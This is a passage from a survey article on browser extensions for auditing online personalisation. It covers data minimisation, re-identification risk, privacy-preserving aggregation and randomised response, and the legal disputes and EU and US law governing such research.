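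Extensions can now obtain much of what once required a proxy. Bell, Allman and Kuperman built a Chrome extension that logged events inside the browser (*On Browser-Level Event Logging*, 2012). Under Chrome's Manifest V3, an extension can still observe the addresses and headers of requests, and often the data sent with them. With the right permissions, it can also read cookies, including those that a page's own scripts cannot read.

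The main gap is the content of replies, which Firefox lets extensions read but Chrome's ordinary interface for watching requests does not supply. On Chrome, researchers can use the browser's debugging tools, which display a warning to the participant, or insert code that copies data as the page's scripts receive it. Both methods are more fragile than reading the finished page. Permissions are another obstacle, because a Chrome extension that watches a tracker's requests needs access to the tracker's domain as well as to the page that contacted it. A study of all trackers would in practice need access to almost every site, which is hard to reconcile with the store's rule against unnecessary collection.

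| | Extension | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Final text and layout | Yes | Only by reconstruction |
| Scrolling, active tab, visibility | Yes | Generally no |
| Cookies and data sent out | Mostly, with extra permissions | Yes, if routed through it |
| Requests to trackers | Yes, with access to their domains | Yes, if routed through it |
| Content of replies | Firefox yes; Chrome only by workarounds | Yes, if routed through it |
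| Network address the site sees | Participant's | Usually the proxy's |
| What the device must accept | The extension and its permissions | Routing and a root certificate |
| What an attacker could reach | Sites the permissions cover | Routed traffic; potentially any site with the signing key |

### Where researchers still use proxies

Academic researchers still use decrypting proxies, but the recent examples are mostly laboratory studies. *Big Help or Big Brother?* ran its proxy on a dedicated laptop. *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026) had an automated browser scroll through feeds on the social networks X and Mastodon for about five minutes at a time while Mitmproxy captured all its traffic. In a laboratory study, the root certificate is on the researchers' own machine, so no volunteer's bank account is at risk and no volunteer drops out because pages load slowly.

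Recent academic projects with panels of volunteers, including those by Ulloa and colleagues, GESIS and the National Internet Observatory, have used extensions. Christner and colleagues rated all three proxy tools they compared as technically complex and relatively intrusive for participants. They rated the two extensions, one of them an early version of WebTrack, as less intrusive. Most questions about personalised news, prices or health information concern what appeared on the screen, which an extension records more directly than a proxy does. The case for using a proxy with volunteers is stronger when researchers want to know what trackers learned about real people over years of browsing, since a clean laptop has no such history.

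## How to limit what is captured

A participant in a study of personalised news might read an article about a new tram line in the *City Gazette*, see an advertisement for a diabetes medicine next to it, and then pay a bill on her bank's website. The researchers want the headlines, and perhaps the advertisement, since an advertiser may have targeted her with it, but they don't need her bank balance.

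Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. In a browser study, researchers have to apply it at six points.

| Decision | A possible rule | Effect on this participant's records |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Record news sites only | The bank's pages stay out |
| Page | Skip account and payment pages | Her *Gazette* subscription details stay out |
| Element | Copy headlines and advertisements, not comments | Other readers' remarks stay out |
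| Field | Keep the advertiser's name but not the full link | Any identifier hidden in the link stays out |
| Time | Record for four weeks and round times to the hour | Her daily routine is harder to reconstruct |
| Storage | Keep the advertisement's category and delete the copy | A later break-in reveals less |

The first rule deals with the bank page. The advertisement is harder to handle because it appears on a page the researchers want, and it could be both evidence of targeting and a clue to her health. It may also show neither, if every reader of the *Gazette* got the same one.

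### Robin's allowlist

Robin's designers used an allowlist to limit which sites were captured. Bodo and colleagues expected it to contain several hundred sites, which they grouped into categories: Dutch and foreign news, political parties, health information, blogs and forums, shops, price comparison, entertainment, search engines, reference works and social media. Most categories had subdivisions; shops, for example, included auction and travel sites. The researchers wanted to avoid the websites of banks and doctors altogether.

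To add a site, a researcher had to justify it in writing. The draft form asks for the address, the category and the research question that the site would help to answer. Most of the other questions are about what the researchers might capture by accident:

- private groups, messages or chats
- personal data about people outside the study, such as the authors of comments
- usernames, passwords, email addresses and financial information
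- information about health, political beliefs or sexual orientation
- anything else sensitive, such as psychological quizzes.

If the answer is yes, the researcher usually has to list the addresses of the relevant pages, which also helps in deciding which pages to capture. In a final box, the researcher describes measures to protect privacy.

Bodo and colleagues include a sample justification for the websites of political parties. They wanted to know whether parties personalise their own sites, how broad a range of information citizens receive during a campaign, and whether people whose news becomes more personalised visit party sites more often. The only extra safeguard they listed was a filter for personal data in comment sections. Records from the party sites alone might answer the first question, but the last requires each person's news reading and visits to party sites in the same file.

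A privacy steering committee oversaw the researchers. It had equal numbers of members from the university and from CentERdata, the organisation that ran the survey panel, plus an outsider who knew about privacy and research ethics. The committee could veto anything that affected the panel, including the site categories, the consent form and the technical design. Bodo and colleagues write that a joint board of this kind should approve each site, although their draft form has lines only for the project's leaders and CentERdata.

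Giving CentERdata a say was probably the most useful part of this arrangement. Its business depended on panel members staying for other studies, so it had its own reasons to refuse. For example, it insisted on filtering out home and email addresses, which the researchers could legally have collected.

Participants could read online why each site was on the list. The researchers hoped this would build trust, and writing the reasons down forced them to work out why they wanted each site. But the process took a lot of time, and it was hard to predict which sites would matter. Adding a site later might mean asking every participant for consent again. Bodo and colleagues accepted that the list probably made their research less useful and less valid, and they expected this loss to be greater for commerce than for politics.

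### Why filters fail without warning

Even a listed site can contain data that researchers don't want. On the *Gazette*'s website, the participant might type a password, pay for a subscription or write to an editor. Robin's team therefore wrote filters for each site to remove passwords, financial data such as card numbers, private correspondence, and the personal data of people who had not consented.

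Like selectors, these filters could stop working when a site changed. For example, a filter might delete whatever the *Gazette*'s payment form sends under the label `card_number`. If the newspaper's programmers change the label to `payment_id`, the filter finds nothing to delete, and the next subscriber's card number goes into the database. The filter raises no alarm, because most pages contain no card number.

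Bodo and colleagues warn that even a subtle change to a website can make a filter obsolete, and they don't guarantee that their filters remove everything. A broken filter can be harder to notice than a broken selector, because only the selector leaves a gap in the data.

Researchers can check for broken filters by planting data. A team member visits each listed site with a test account, enters an invented password and card number, and then searches the database for them. A daily test would catch many failures quickly, but it would miss those on versions of a page that the test account never sees, as may happen on personalised sites.

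### Allowlists and denylists

Roxy recorded every unencrypted page except those on a denylist. Menchen-Trevino and Karr adapted existing lists to exclude adult sites, banks and personal social networks, and participants could add other sites. The server checked each request against the general list and the participant's additions, and passed matching pages on without saving them.

Researchers lose evidence when an allowlist omits a relevant site. If a participant gets most of her political news from a neighbourhood forum that is not on the list, she will appear to hardly follow politics. Christner and colleagues therefore recommend denylists for exploratory studies, in which people may use sources the researchers have never heard of. Adam and colleagues' finding that most political content appeared outside news sites also supports this approach.

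When a denylist omits a sensitive site, participants lose privacy. The list may include every large bank but not a small credit union, a clinic's appointment page or a new forum for people with diabetes. Even a list as long as the one GESIS uses can't include a site that opened last week. Researchers may discover the omission only when they find the page in their data.

For a study of how known newspapers personalise their front pages, an allowlist is clearly better because it excludes little relevant data. A study of where people come across political news needs to cover more sites. It could save full content from sites on an allowlist, nothing from sites on a denylist and only the domain name from all others. This would show that someone visited a neighbourhood forum without copying what people wrote there, although a domain name can itself be sensitive.

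### What participants can control

Participants know better than researchers which of their pages are private. When participants returned to Roxy after 30 minutes of inactivity, it prompted them to choose a regular session, a private session without recording, or a guest session for anyone else using the computer. They could also open a list of every saved page, delete individual pages and block a site from then on. However, the explanation of the private session included the request "Please use this option sparingly to help the research project."

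Haim and Nienierza let participants pause the plug-in and log in to inspect or delete what it had collected. Tracking Exposed, a group that studies personalisation on YouTube, left recording off until the participant turned it on. Participants could set how long the group kept their records, from two weeks to a year, with six months as the default. The extension created a cryptographic key that participants used, in place of a name or email address, to prove which records were theirs, so someone who lost the key would have trouble getting them deleted.

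Participants can make a better-informed choice about what to share after the browsing has happened. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's opinions of chatbot answers change once they have acted on them. The study's browser extension kept the domains, page titles and times of visits on the participant's own computer. When a later email seemed related to an earlier chatbot conversation, the extension displayed the period between the two and asked whether the participant would share the relevant browsing from it. If the participant refused, that history stayed on the computer.

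There is little evidence on how much people use such controls. Nobody in Haim and Nienierza's study deleted anything. Participants may have been comfortable with the recording, forgotten that they could delete records, or found it too much trouble. The study was small and collected only public Facebook posts, and people who strongly disliked being watched had presumably not signed up. In the two-week trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, most of the eight participants had few worries about data collection, though one called the research "a bit personal". These studies can't show whether people would protect themselves in a project that recorded far more, so it would be unwise to collect sensitive pages by default and count on participants to remove them.

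Controls also change the data. If the participant deletes the page with the diabetes advertisement, an analyst may conclude that she never received it. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a partial remedy in CANDOR, a system for donating records that people have obtained from platforms. Donors choose which platforms, types of data and dates to include. CANDOR stores these choices with the records, so researchers can distinguish data that a donor withheld from data that are missing for other reasons. An extension could mark pauses and deletions in the same way, but the marks would reveal when a participant had something she wanted to keep private.

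### Why removing names is not enough

Replacing a participant's name with a code hides her identity from a casual reader of the file, but her browsing record can still reveal it.

Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, examined 9,151,243 website visits by 2,148 people in Germany during October 2018. They listed each person's most visited domains, ignoring the order, and checked whether anyone else had the same list. With four domains per list, 95% of people had a unique list. When they drew domains at random from a unique person's top five, they needed 2.45 on average to single that person out.

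To identify a participant from a unique row in the file, an attacker would need to know from another source which sites that person visits. But a relative, an employer or an advertising company might know that the participant regularly uses the *Gazette*, the websites of a particular school and a chess club, and a diabetes forum. If only one row fits, the attacker can read everything else in it.

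Oliveira and colleagues also tested whether they could recognise people from their later browsing. They built each person's list of domains from ten hours of browsing and looked for a match in the next ten hours. They correctly matched 80% of people using ten domains per person and 90% using fifteen. The dataset covered about two thousand people, and more people would share the same four domains in a dataset of two million. The test also compared adjacent periods, whereas browsing habits change over the years.

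Recording only an allowlist of sites avoids capturing many secrets, but the remaining records are still not anonymous. When Oliveira and colleagues kept only visits to the 100 most popular domains, 0.2% of the total, a list of five domains was still enough to single out 82% of people. When they kept only 25 domains, about half were still unique. Tracking Exposed rightly treated both a participant's pseudonym and the sequence of videos they watched as personal data, and showed the sequence only to that participant.

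The risk also grows the longer researchers keep the records. Robin's team planned to delete the unprocessed personal data five years after the project's last publication. This allowed other scientists to check the results, but each new article restarted the five-year period.

### Classifying content on the participant's computer

If researchers need to know only that a participant saw a health advertisement, the extension can classify the advertisement in her browser and send them the label "health" without sending the page.

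Several recent extensions, though not designed for audits, show that ordinary browsers can do this kind of work. *FakeZero* (2025) describes a misinformation detector for Facebook and X that runs a 64.5-megabyte language model in the browser and takes less than 8 milliseconds per post on average. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) presents a Firefox extension with a small language model that can also generate text, such as suggestions for the user's next search. According to the paper, browsers can now run models with several billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

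Participants need to be able to trust that the content stays on their computer. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026), which describes an extension that checks every page for phishing and other threats, reports which servers the extension's model contacted during a full session. The model contacted only the server that held its files and, in the demonstration version, a public site that supplied two software modules. An audit team could publish the same kind of test.

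A tool described as "local" may still send data to another computer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe their topic classifier as on-device, but it is a 70-billion-parameter model that runs "in the backend". Few laptops could run a model of that size, so the conversations probably went to a server. Participants and ethics boards should ask whose computer runs the model.

Crude rules can also remove the evidence. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a study based on screenshots, used a text-recognition model on the participant's computer to detect words connected with finance, health and other sensitive subjects, and never saved an image that contained them. In the *Gazette* study, such a rule would rightly discard the bank page, but it would also discard the tram article because of the diabetes advertisement beside it.

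Classifier errors are a bigger problem when the content researchers are looking for is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 advertisements concern health, and that a classifier correctly identifies 9 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. It would count about 29 health advertisements, of which about 20 would be mistakes. Researchers who have not kept the original advertisements cannot check the labels and correct the total, so they need a separate sample from volunteers who agree to share full records to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

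### Adding up reports without reading them

Some questions concern the whole panel. For example, knowing how many other people saw an advertisement helps to judge whether the advertiser targeted a participant. *Beyond content analysis* (Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues, 2019) presents eyeWnder, a browser extension that treats an advertisement as targeted if it follows one person across unusually many websites while unusually few people see it. The extension can count the websites by itself, but it needs reports from everyone to count the people.

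The eyeWnder protocol lets a server add up the reports without reading any one of them. Each pair of participants' computers derives a shared secret number from cryptographic keys. One computer adds the number to its report and the other subtracts it. For example, of three participants, A, B and C, only A and C saw the diabetes advertisement. A and B share the secret number 57, A and C share 20, and B and C share 31.

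- A reports 1 + 57 + 20 = 78.
- B reports 0 − 57 + 31 = −26.
- C reports 1 − 20 − 31 = −50.

The server adds 78, −26 and −50 and gets 2, the right count. The separate numbers tell it nothing about who saw the advertisement.

The real protocol has to handle thousands of advertisements, and no participant knows which ones the others have seen. Each extension therefore fills in a count-min sketch, a compact table of counters. In every row, a different formula assigns each advertisement to a column, and the extension adds 1 to that cell. Two advertisements may share a cell in one row but are unlikely to share one in every row. The server adds up all the tables, finds an advertisement's cell in each row and takes the smallest number as the estimated count, since sharing can only make a counter too high.

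The advertisements' addresses could reveal people's interests, so the extensions must also hide them from the main server. A second server holds a secret key and helps each extension turn an address into a code number. The extension scrambles the address first, so the second server can't read it either. The main server can then calculate how many people saw a typical advertisement without identifying what was advertised.

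The overhead is small. The table takes up about 200 kilobytes, compared with 3.5 kilobytes for a plain list of the 35 different advertisements that the average user saw. Exchanging keys among 50,000 users adds 1.9 megabytes. The extension handles both once a week, in the background.

Missing reports are the weak point. If C closes her laptop before reporting, the secret numbers no longer cancel out and the total is meaningless. The server then has to tell the others who is missing, and their computers send adjusted reports. Iordanou and colleagues assume that the server follows these rules, even if it tries to learn what it can. A dishonest server could receive C's report, claim that she was missing and collect adjusted reports from the others. It could then work out C's own table by subtracting the adjusted total from the original one.

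Another approach splits each person's answer between two organisations. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) explains it for audits of hiring software. If the answer is *x* and *r* is a random number, one organisation receives *x* + *r* and the other *x* − *r*. With *x* = 1 and *r* = 37, the shares are 38 and −36. Their average is 1, but neither organisation can work that out alone. To count how many people saw an advertisement, each organisation adds up its own shares, and the two combine only their totals.

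He and colleagues describe a version in which a third party receives the private value and creates the shares, so participants have to trust that party during this step. A browser extension could create the shares on the participant's computer instead. Either way, the protection fails if the two organisations pool their individual shares.

It is unclear whether limiting what is captured would persuade more people to take part. In a survey of 833 European job seekers, respondents put privacy risks first when they ranked the features of an audit directly, but the purpose of the audit and the payment mattered more when they chose between complete scenarios.

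### Adding noise to each answer

With randomised response, the participant's computer deliberately changes some answers to wrong ones. The researchers can't trust any single answer, but they know how often the computer does this, so they can correct the total.

Suppose that 1,000 participants' extensions answer the question "Did this person see a health advertisement this week?" Each extension reports the truth with probability 0.75 and the opposite with probability 0.25. If 10% of participants really saw one, the expected share of "yes" reports is

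0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30.

The researchers see about 30% and reverse the calculation:

estimated exposure = (observed share − 0.25) / 0.5 = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10.

The price is precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) / 0.5 ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. With truthful answers it would be about 0.9 points. In practice, the researchers could say only that the true figure probably lies between 4% and 16%, instead of between 8% and 12%. To regain the lost precision they would need more than nine times as many participants.

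In return, every participant can plausibly deny her answer. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who saw a health advertisement as from someone who didn't (0.75 against 0.25). Differential privacy, the mathematical theory behind such guarantees, expresses this ratio as a privacy parameter, *ε* = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, where smaller values mean stronger protection. If an outsider initially gives a participant a 10% chance of having seen such an advertisement, a "yes" raises that chance to only 25%.

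That protection weakens with repetition. If the extension answered the same question about the same week ten times, with fresh noise each time, the researchers could look at which answer was more common. The extension should therefore draw its answer once and reuse it. Answers to new questions about related facts also let the researchers infer more.

Adding noise later distorts the results much less. If the researchers collected truthful answers and added noise only to the published total, the same *ε* would typically add an error of one or two people in 1,000. Research on noise in published totals found fairness measures reliable at an *ε* of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at 0.05 with more than 5,000. But participants would then have to trust the researchers with their truthful answers, whereas noise added in the browser protects them even if someone breaks into the research server.

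### Questions that smaller records cannot answer

Each of these methods rules out some questions for good, because nobody can go back to the original page.

| What the researchers receive | What they can still estimate | What they can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields, linked to a participant code | Whether people with diabetes saw the advertisement more often | What else was on the page |
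| The label "health", linked to a code | How many health advertisements each person received | Which product it was, or whether the label was right |
| Totals for the whole panel | How many people saw each coded advertisement | Who they were and what they had in common |
| One randomised answer per person | Roughly what share of people saw a health advertisement | Whether a particular person did, or how common a rare exposure is |

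The loss matters for research on personalisation, which depends on comparing people. Researchers who know only that 100 people saw an advertisement cannot tell whether the advertiser targeted people with diabetes or chose viewers at random. They can ask for separate totals for people with and without diabetes, but they have to choose the groups before collecting the data, and a total for a very small group may reveal who its members are. Randomised answers give particularly poor estimates for rare events. If only 1% of participants saw an advertisement, the standard error in the example would still be 2.8 percentage points, and the estimate could easily be below zero.

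Researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for should begin with fuller records from a few well-informed volunteers. They can use those records to choose categories and measure the classifier's errors, then give the larger panel an extension that sends much less data. The eyeWnder team did something similar. They developed the private protocol for normal operation but tested their method on complete data from 100 paid users who had agreed to share it.

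## What the law permits and how platforms have responded

A participant can agree to let researchers record her screen, but some of the posts on it come from friends who have not agreed. European law also limits what the researchers may do with the records. Platforms may object too, because many forbid automated copying in their terms of service.

### What European data protection law requires

Bodo and colleagues designed Robin under a 1995 European directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive in May 2018 but kept its main principles. Both laws apply to personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and the researchers keep the key separately, still count as personal data. Browsing records are hard to anonymise because a few domains are often enough to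 single someone out.

The law is stricter about health, political opinions and other special categories of data, which nobody may process unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, has published a draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The draft extends these categories to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. A single diabetes advertisement might not count, but a year of visits to a diabetes forum almost certainly would.

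Robin's team relied on explicit consent because they found no scientific research exception that covered their data collection. Participants had to agree actively after learning what the researchers would collect and why, and a clause in the fine print would not have counted. The GDPR lets EU countries pass laws authorising research on sensitive data, as Germany, France and Denmark have. Even in those countries, an extension needs consent because the EU's e-Privacy Directive requires it before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there.

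Consent also has to be freely given, and payment can undermine it. The EDPB sees no problem in compensating people for lost earnings, but has doubts once the payment makes up a significant part of someone's regular income. Participants can also withdraw their consent, so a study can lose records long after collecting them. Anything the researchers did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful, but they must then stop using that person's data and, unless they have another legal basis, delete or anonymise them.

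### Open data and questions nobody has asked yet

Two legal principles restrict how much of the data they collect researchers can keep. Purpose limitation requires them to define the purpose before they collect the data, and storage limitation requires them to delete personal data they no longer need for that purpose. These principles can conflict with good reasons for keeping everything, since researchers may think of a new question later or have to defend an old result.

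The Amsterdam project was planned as several studies over several years, so the team could not list its questions in advance. Bodo and colleagues defined the purpose as "research into the effects of personalized communication". The GDPR was not yet in force, but they cited a passage in it that lets people consent to an area of research when the exact purpose isn't known.

The EDPB calls this broad consent and has now described its limits. It considers "scientific research" too vague a purpose, but accepts a field such as cancer research or the sociology of crime. Robin's wording is probably about as specific as those examples. Researchers who rely on broad consent should publish details of each new project so participants can decide whether to withdraw, and should consider extra safeguards such as an expiry date or an independent oversight body. Robin's privacy steering committee would have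 been a good start, although the EDPB suggests that such a body might also include a participant representative.

If a new project falls outside the research area participants agreed to, or outside what they could reasonably expect, the researchers must ask for consent again. A team that collected headlines to study personalisation could probably use them later to study political diversity, but it would need new consent to infer from visit times which participants have insomnia. Broad consent also doesn't permit researchers to store data without a reason. They must be able to explain which data they expect to use and how, though they don't need a complete plan for future studies.

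Open data requirements conflict more directly with the law. The Dutch universities' code of conduct at the time told scientists to keep raw data for at least five years and make them available to colleagues on request. But publishing personal data for anyone to use for any purpose, without the participants' consent, would have been illegal. The team could publish aggregated results, such as regression tables, because these are not personal data. Bodo and colleagues recommended that an ethics committee give journal reviewers only the data they needed to check an analysis. A working group within the project handled other requests for access. The team stored its data with SURF, the Dutch national provider of research computing, because universities typically lacked the expertise to secure such data.

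The team's rule was to delete the data five years after the last publication. This would be harder to defend today if the team kept publishing, because each new publication would delay deletion. The EDPB accepts that researchers may keep data so that others can verify their results, and that they may set a criterion for deletion instead of a date. But it also expects them to review regularly whether they still need data they keep for a long time.

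### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Under one of them, whether data counted as personal would have depended on who held the data. A coded file would then be personal data for the team with the key, but perhaps not for another university that received only the file. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, data protection authorities strongly urged lawmakers to reject this change, which they expected to narrow the definition significantly.

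The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that a leaked draft from the EU's governments dropped the change within weeks of the authorities' opinion of February 2026. The governments' draft of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a draft of 3 September brought part of the idea back. That draft leaves the general definition alone but says that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the people in them. The governments were still negotiating then, so it is too early for researchers to plan around either version.

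Even if the September wording becomes law, it would do little for the team running an extension, because the team can usually identify its own participants. It might make it easier to share coded records with other universities, but only if the recipient could not identify anyone, which is difficult to show for browsing histories. The same draft revises the cookie rules and adds a limited exemption for measuring certain advertisements, which would not obviously remove a research extension's need for consent.

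### Friends who never agreed

Suppose a participant's friend posts on a social network that her brother is in hospital with diabetes. Researchers who copy the post are processing personal data about both the friend and her brother, and the participant's consent covers neither of them.

For ordinary personal data, researchers may not need consent from the people whose data they capture. A public university can often rely on a law that gives it the task of doing research. A private institute can argue that its legitimate interest in the research outweighs the effect on those people, and the EDPB gives genuine research considerable weight in that comparison. In principle, researchers must also inform those people, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

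The brother's diabetes is a harder problem because it is health data. The exception for sensitive facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves does not apply when a friend or relative posts them, even if anyone can read the post. Haim and Nienierza's rule of keeping only public posts therefore protects private conversations but does not fully solve the legal problem. Unless a national research law covers the case, the safest course is to remove such details before storing anything, as Robin's filters were meant to do.

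### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The best-known dispute over a research extension also concerned people who had not consented. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) ran the Ad Observatory, a public website about political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers supplied its data by installing Ad Observer, an extension that sent the researchers the political advertisements Facebook showed each volunteer.

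Facebook says in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021) that it warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the tool. In October, two weeks before the US presidential election, it sent a formal letter demanding that they stop. It disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the researchers, this happened hours after Edelson told Facebook that they were studying disinformation on the platform around the time of the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

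Clark, a product manager at Facebook, accused the researchers of unauthorised scraping with an extension that evaded the company's detection systems. He wrote that it collected usernames, profile links and Facebook's explanations of why a person saw an advertisement, and that some of the data concerned users who had neither installed it nor consented. He also wrote that the researchers had declined Facebook's offer of a more comprehensive, privacy-protected dataset on advertising in the 2020 election. He linked the decision to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

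In *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts* (NYU Tandon School of Engineering), the researchers replied that they collected identifying information "only about Facebook's advertisers" and that the company was using privacy as a pretext. Members of the US Senate (2021) noted in a letter to Facebook that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension took nothing from outside the frame of the advertisement. Mozilla, which had recommended the extension to its users, also rejected Facebook's reasoning (Common Dreams, 2021).

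The two accounts may be compatible. Advertisers also have names and profiles on Facebook, and they had not installed the extension. If Clark meant them, his statement was accurate but his privacy argument was weak, because people who pay to spread a political message can't expect the same privacy as someone's friends. Clark did not say who the users were or give an example of a private person whose data the researchers had taken.

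The FTC rejected the legal part of Facebook's case within two days. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg in a letter that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the order had required Facebook's action, and that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Facebook had by then acknowledged the error. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, it explained that the researchers had violated privacy terms it had written in response to the order, not the order itself.

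Levine did not tell Facebook to restore the accounts, and said it was not the FTC's role to settle individual disputes between the company and others. Facebook could no longer claim that it had no choice, but it could still enforce its own terms. The researchers told Fortune (2021) that the extension was still sending them data after the ban. It could do so because it ran in the volunteers' browsers and did not depend on the researchers' accounts.

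A similar project in Germany did end. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, released a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed in its users' feeds, and about 1,500 volunteers installed it. In May 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that it was breaking the ban on automated collection. The company also alleged that the project breached the GDPR, because the feeds contained pictures from people who had not joined it.

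AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were only sharing their own feeds and that its server deleted other people's data as soon as it arrived. The first argument does not address the privacy of the people in the pictures. The second is stronger, but the data still left the volunteer's computer, and European law applies once someone collects data, however briefly they keep it. Removing other people's data inside the browser would have been a stronger defence.

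No court examined these arguments. Facebook had spoken of "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter, which the group took as a threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson denied this to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Because it could not risk a lawsuit against so large a company, the group ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted its data, leaving only anonymised copies with its media partners.

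### Terms of service and US computer-access law

Facebook could act against the NYU researchers without going to court because terms of service are a contract with each account holder, and a company can close the account of someone who breaks them. Volunteers' accounts could be closed too, and AlgorithmWatch built its add-on so that Facebook could not identify its volunteers. A platform may regard such protections as evading detection, which was one of Clark's complaints about Ad Observer.

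US researchers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under the Act. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, an ordinary audit could be a crime. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Act for this reason, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act.

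The Supreme Court narrowed the Act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, an extension that copies a participant's feed for her does not reach anything closed to her, because she is entitled to open that feed herself. But the Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can limit someone's access.

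Contract law remains a greater risk. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that the company hiQ had probably not broken the Act by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The US Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not cover someone who studies a website's news feed, and it does not prevent companies from suing.

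Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee that a platform will not act against them if they meet certain conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook in 2018 to add one to its terms for journalism and research in the public interest, and more than 200 researchers supported the request in an open letter the next year. The institute was still asking for one when Facebook disabled the NYU accounts in 2021.

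### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone further and given researchers a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies to online platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, Google, TikTok, Temu, Zalando and Booking.com among the companies affected, and the Commission added ChatGPT and Reddit in August 2026. Article 40 does not cover the websites of ordinary newspapers, small shops and clinics.

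Researchers can use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act in two ways. Under paragraph 12, a platform must give them data that are publicly accessible on its site, such as public posts. Under paragraph 4, they can apply through a national regulator for the platform's internal data. The second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced these rules, which set out how platforms must share internal data with researchers whom a regulator has vetted.

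In both cases, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A study of whether a shopping platform discriminates between customers might qualify, but a study only of whether hotel prices vary would have more difficulty. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered such research.

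The Commission has enforced paragraph 12 against the social network X. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for several breaches of the Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to the obstacles X created for researchers. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It steered rejected applicants towards paid access, although the Commission considers that charging researchers unlawfully restricts their use of public data.

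The most important finding for auditors in the Commission's decision is that terms of service contradict paragraph 12 if they ban the independent collection of public data. According to Marsh and Seiling, eligible researchers may scrape such data without asking first. The platform may still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove their eligibility.

X has agreed to remove the ban for eligible researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, giving X six months to make the changes before an outside audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in that audit. X is also challenging the fine in court, with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M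 EU Digital Transparency Case*. A ruling for X could overturn the Commission's view of scraping.

### Whether Article 40 protects an extension

According to Marsh and Seiling, the decision against X concerns researchers who collect public data themselves. A browser extension collects what a platform shows to a logged-in volunteer, and only some of that is public.

When the social network places the *Gazette*'s story third in a participant's feed, the story is public because anyone can look it up, so an eligible researcher has a good argument that the network can't forbid an extension to copy it. But an audit of personalisation needs to record that this participant saw the story third, which nobody else can look up. The network could accept that the story is public and still object to recording its position. Posts visible only to the participant's friends are clearly outside paragraph 12.

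If Facebook complained to AlgorithmWatch today, the group could cite the Commission's reasoning to challenge a general ban on automated collection. It would still have to answer the complaint about people who had not consented, because the GDPR continues to apply alongside Article 40. Article 40(4) offers firmer legal support for obtaining the order of posts in a feed, but researchers would receive the platform's own records instead of a copy of what appeared on a volunteer's screen.

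## Who agrees to be observed, and who drops out

A study that is legal and draws no objections from the platforms still needs people who will install its software and keep it running. Robin's designers planned to recruit 1,600 people. When Bodo and colleagues tested the consent process, half of the people they asked agreed, and the rate was slightly lower in the actual recruitment.

### From invitation to usable data

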